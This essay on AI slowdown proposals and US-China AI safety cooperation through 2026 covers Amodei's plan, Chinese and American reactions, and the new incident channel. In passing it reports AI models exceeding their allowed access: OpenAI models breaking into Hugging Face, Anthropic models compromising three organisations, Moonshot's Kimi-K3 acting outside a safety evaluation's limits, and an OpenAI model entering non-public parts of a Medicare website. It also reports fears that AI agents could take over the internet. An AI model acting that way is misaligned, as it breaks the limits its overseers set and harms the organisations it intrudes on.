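Amodei had published his essay on 12 September, three days before reports of Musk's testing proposal. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared this could outpace people's ability to control it. Second, the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet.

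Only the last of the three steps in Amodei's plan needs China. First, companies admit outside evaluators, which each can do unilaterally. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

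But Amodei also hoped that slowing down might give safety research "even an extra year or two". By his own rule, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and estimates of that lead range from three to nine months, so the United States can't safely take that much time alone. The weak version of Musk's claim therefore looks right about slowing down, which is an important measure that fails without China.

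Musk shared the essay within about an hour and wrote "Dario is right". According to another Chinese report, 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), he later explained that he agreed about the danger but not with the whole plan. At the All-In Summit he mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for warning of a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many shares they would like.

### Suspicion in China and the United States

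Many in China saw the call to slow down as an attempt to keep China behind. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Global Times that the leading companies wanted to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". The newspaper pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion on the stock market and had not slowed its own work. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" when asked about Amodei's view of a Chinese lead.

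The Global Times is a state newspaper and not a neutral source, but part of its complaint is fair. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) noted that Amodei wanted to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible" and supported export controls on advanced chips. He held the same position in November, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

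The three games leave out this problem because they treat the two countries as equals. Suppose that in the stag hunt China values joint restraint at 2 instead of 4, because it would keep China in second place. If the United States holds back, China still gets 3 by racing. If the United States races, China gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China would now do better by racing in either case, and no American assurance would change that. Better terms, such as access to more chips, might. But more chips for China would also shrink the lead that allows the United States to slow down alone. Both Amodei's plan and Musk's face this dilemma.

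China can reject an American plan and still take the danger seriously. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thought China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Yet in the same week China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, the cybersecurity risks of frontier models and AI that improves itself. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. This is better evidence for Musk's third premise than his recollections of 2023, although a published framework does not show how Chinese companies behave.

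The American case against cooperating starts from the argument that AI is a race. David Sacks, a former AI official in the Trump White House, was among those who argued that slowing down would only let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to get rules that shield them from competition. The Global Times quoted him with approval.

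Sacks has a point about motives and about slowdown agreements that nobody can verify. But his dare to the companies to slow down voluntarily is hard to reconcile with his warning that slowing down helps China. If any slowdown helps China, he should not want a voluntary one, and if a short one is harmless, the race with China is no reason to reject it. His warning is also no reason to oppose testing models, guarding their weights or reporting incidents, which would reduce the United States' lead very little.

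## What has cooperation with China on AI safety produced since 2023?

Since the 2023 AI Safety Summit, governments have reached several understandings with China on AI, none of them legally binding. In the most practical one, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They have not published any rules for using it.

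### The record to 2025

China attended the ministers' meeting at the next AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not join the 27 countries and the EU that endorsed the ministers' statement. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, and 15 others, including Musk's xAI, voluntarily promised to publish how they would handle severe risks from their models.

The positions were reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China was among about 60 signatories of the summit statement and the United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit against heavy regulation and against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. The statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, so China's signature is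 little evidence of its willingness to accept limits. In New Delhi a year later, the United States and China both endorsed another voluntary declaration.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed in California on 15 November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks while Biden was president.

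In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the two governments had never said together before. The statement was political, with no way to verify compliance, and no treaty followed.

### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the visit, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China would set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The two countries also agreed to new government talks on AI safety. Two months later they had announced few details, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

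Bessent said that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Chow instead attributes both countries' interest to alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, released in April.

In September, a few days before Xi came to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already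 discussed AI at the Geneva talks two years earlier.

The leaders' public remarks on 24 September gave little sign of an agreement. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", said this was China's position too, and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. According to the Chinese account of their talks, Xi also proposed working together to prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*).

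Late the next day the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two commitments. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

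These are political commitments, which either side could drop without breaking a treaty. The two governments published separate accounts of them and used different names for the dialogue. The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry kept calling the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

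### How the incident channel is meant to work

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the channel was meant to let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

Both countries have had incidents of this kind. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations in July. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of a safety evaluation, as Dylan Welch recounts in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

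If an American model escaped from a test and got into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese investigators would find an intrusion coming from American servers and might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could let them know it was an accident and help them stop it.

In a case like this, the United States would have a selfish reason to send the warning, because it would not want China to retaliate. The channel therefore needs less trust than most reciprocal measures. The incentive is weaker if the country responsible thinks nobody will trace the intrusion. A warning would then reveal an embarrassing failure, and perhaps a useful hacking technique, to a rival that might never have found out.

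The governments have not said what would trigger a warning. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The American proposal in New York covered threats to national security, but Bessent later spoke of "serious incidents", which could be much broader.

A case in Australia shows why the definition matters. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June, one of its models entered non-public parts of a government website for Medicare statistics. It found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. A similar incident on a Chinese government website might not threaten national security, but China would probably want to know about it.

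EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent's Treasury negotiated the channel for the United States, but a finance ministry is not an obvious choice to handle an overnight technical emergency.

A crisis line does not guarantee that calls will be answered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points to the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model for crisis communication. He argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond,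 so either could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Some in China saw the same gaps. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, called for the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents each must report and how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one fails to report. Someone involved on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September and that the governments planned to take up specific problems in November.

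### Did the November round take place?

Public evidence does not establish that the dialogue met. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a separate date.

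Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But on 24 November, a caption in an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as due that month.

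Perhaps officials met without announcing it, or the White House counted the leaders' conversation as the promised "exchange". The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "exchange" in the fact sheet was the Shenzhen meeting. But a conversation between presidents would not replace a working session, because somebody has to settle the definitions and procedures that the incident channel lacks.

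It is also unclear whether the two sides have begun to exchange testing practices. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to share best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither subject.

Such an exchange would be easier to arrange than Musk's plan for companies to test each other's models, because a government can describe how it tests without giving a rival access to anything. It could start with the limited, non-sensitive technical information that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested sharing. Some tests would still be hard to share. For example, a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge.

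### The Shenzhen meeting and military AI

The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour. In his opening remarks, Xi spoke of managing differences, while Trump talked about trade, Iran and his friendship with Xi, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower, since it could allow a drone to choose its own target in a small engagement.

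Either version is broader than the 2024 nuclear understanding because it also covers conventional weapons. But both governments published the nuclear understanding in their accounts of the Lima meeting, while news of this one came from a television interview. More than a week after Shenzhen, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each decision, or that someone approves a list of targets in a few seconds.

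### Chips, global rules and verification

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Looser chip controls had been among Xi's main requests in Washington in September, according to Roytburg.

The restrictions hinder cooperation but do not rule it out, since Xi still met Trump. They make joint restraint less attractive to China and add to the suspicion that American safety proposals are meant to keep others behind. Pakistan, a founding member of an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new restrictions among the threats to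 the two countries' improved relations.

Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. These positions are consistent, since rivals can agree not to start a war by accident while still competing. The same reasoning is harder to apply to limits on AI development, where each side's restraint affects who leads.

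The Trump administration also opposes going much beyond bilateral talks. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. After the summit with Xi, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. An incident channel between two countries fits this position, but a treaty with inspectors probably does not.

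At the Security Council on 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China have instead started with an alert system between themselves, and neither has published any means of verification. If either country hid an incident, the other would have to find out through its own intelligence or from the victim.

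### Is the dialogue worth having?

Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls at the embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society event in July that talking to China was a matter of "self-preservation". She argued that the talks would show the United States where Chinese AI was going, what its weaknesses were and how to exploit them. This is a good answer to Americans who think dialogue is a favour to China, because it does not depend on China keeping any promise. But because she made the argument publicly, it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

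Welch's case for talks has more to do with safety. He expected little from the September summit because earlier talks had achieved little, but he thought the two countries should build the channels before they urgently needed them.

*Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, is more sceptical. It judged that the May summit had produced few major new deals and left strategic competition unchanged, and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. This judgement came before the September agreement and covered the whole relationship rather than the AI talks in particular, but it still describes the record since then fairly well. An incident channel is a way of managing tension, and it could be useful even if the competition never ends.

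### Is there a link to the 2023 invitation?

There is no good evidence that inviting China to Bletchley led to the agreements of 2026. By then Sunak and Biden had left office. The new dialogue grew out of Trump's meetings with Xi and the trade talks between Bessent and He. Chow connected the renewed concern about AI to the Mythos model. Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi agreed to hold the Geneva talks, but the timing alone does not show that the summit led to that agreement.

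The clearest link is to the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, which China had agreed at Bletchley to support. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and China was one of 30 countries that nominated members to its advisory panel. The report gave governments a shared account of the evidence on AI risks but did not commit them to act on it. China might have joined such a project later without attending Bletchley, but its participation in this one can be traced to what it agreed there.
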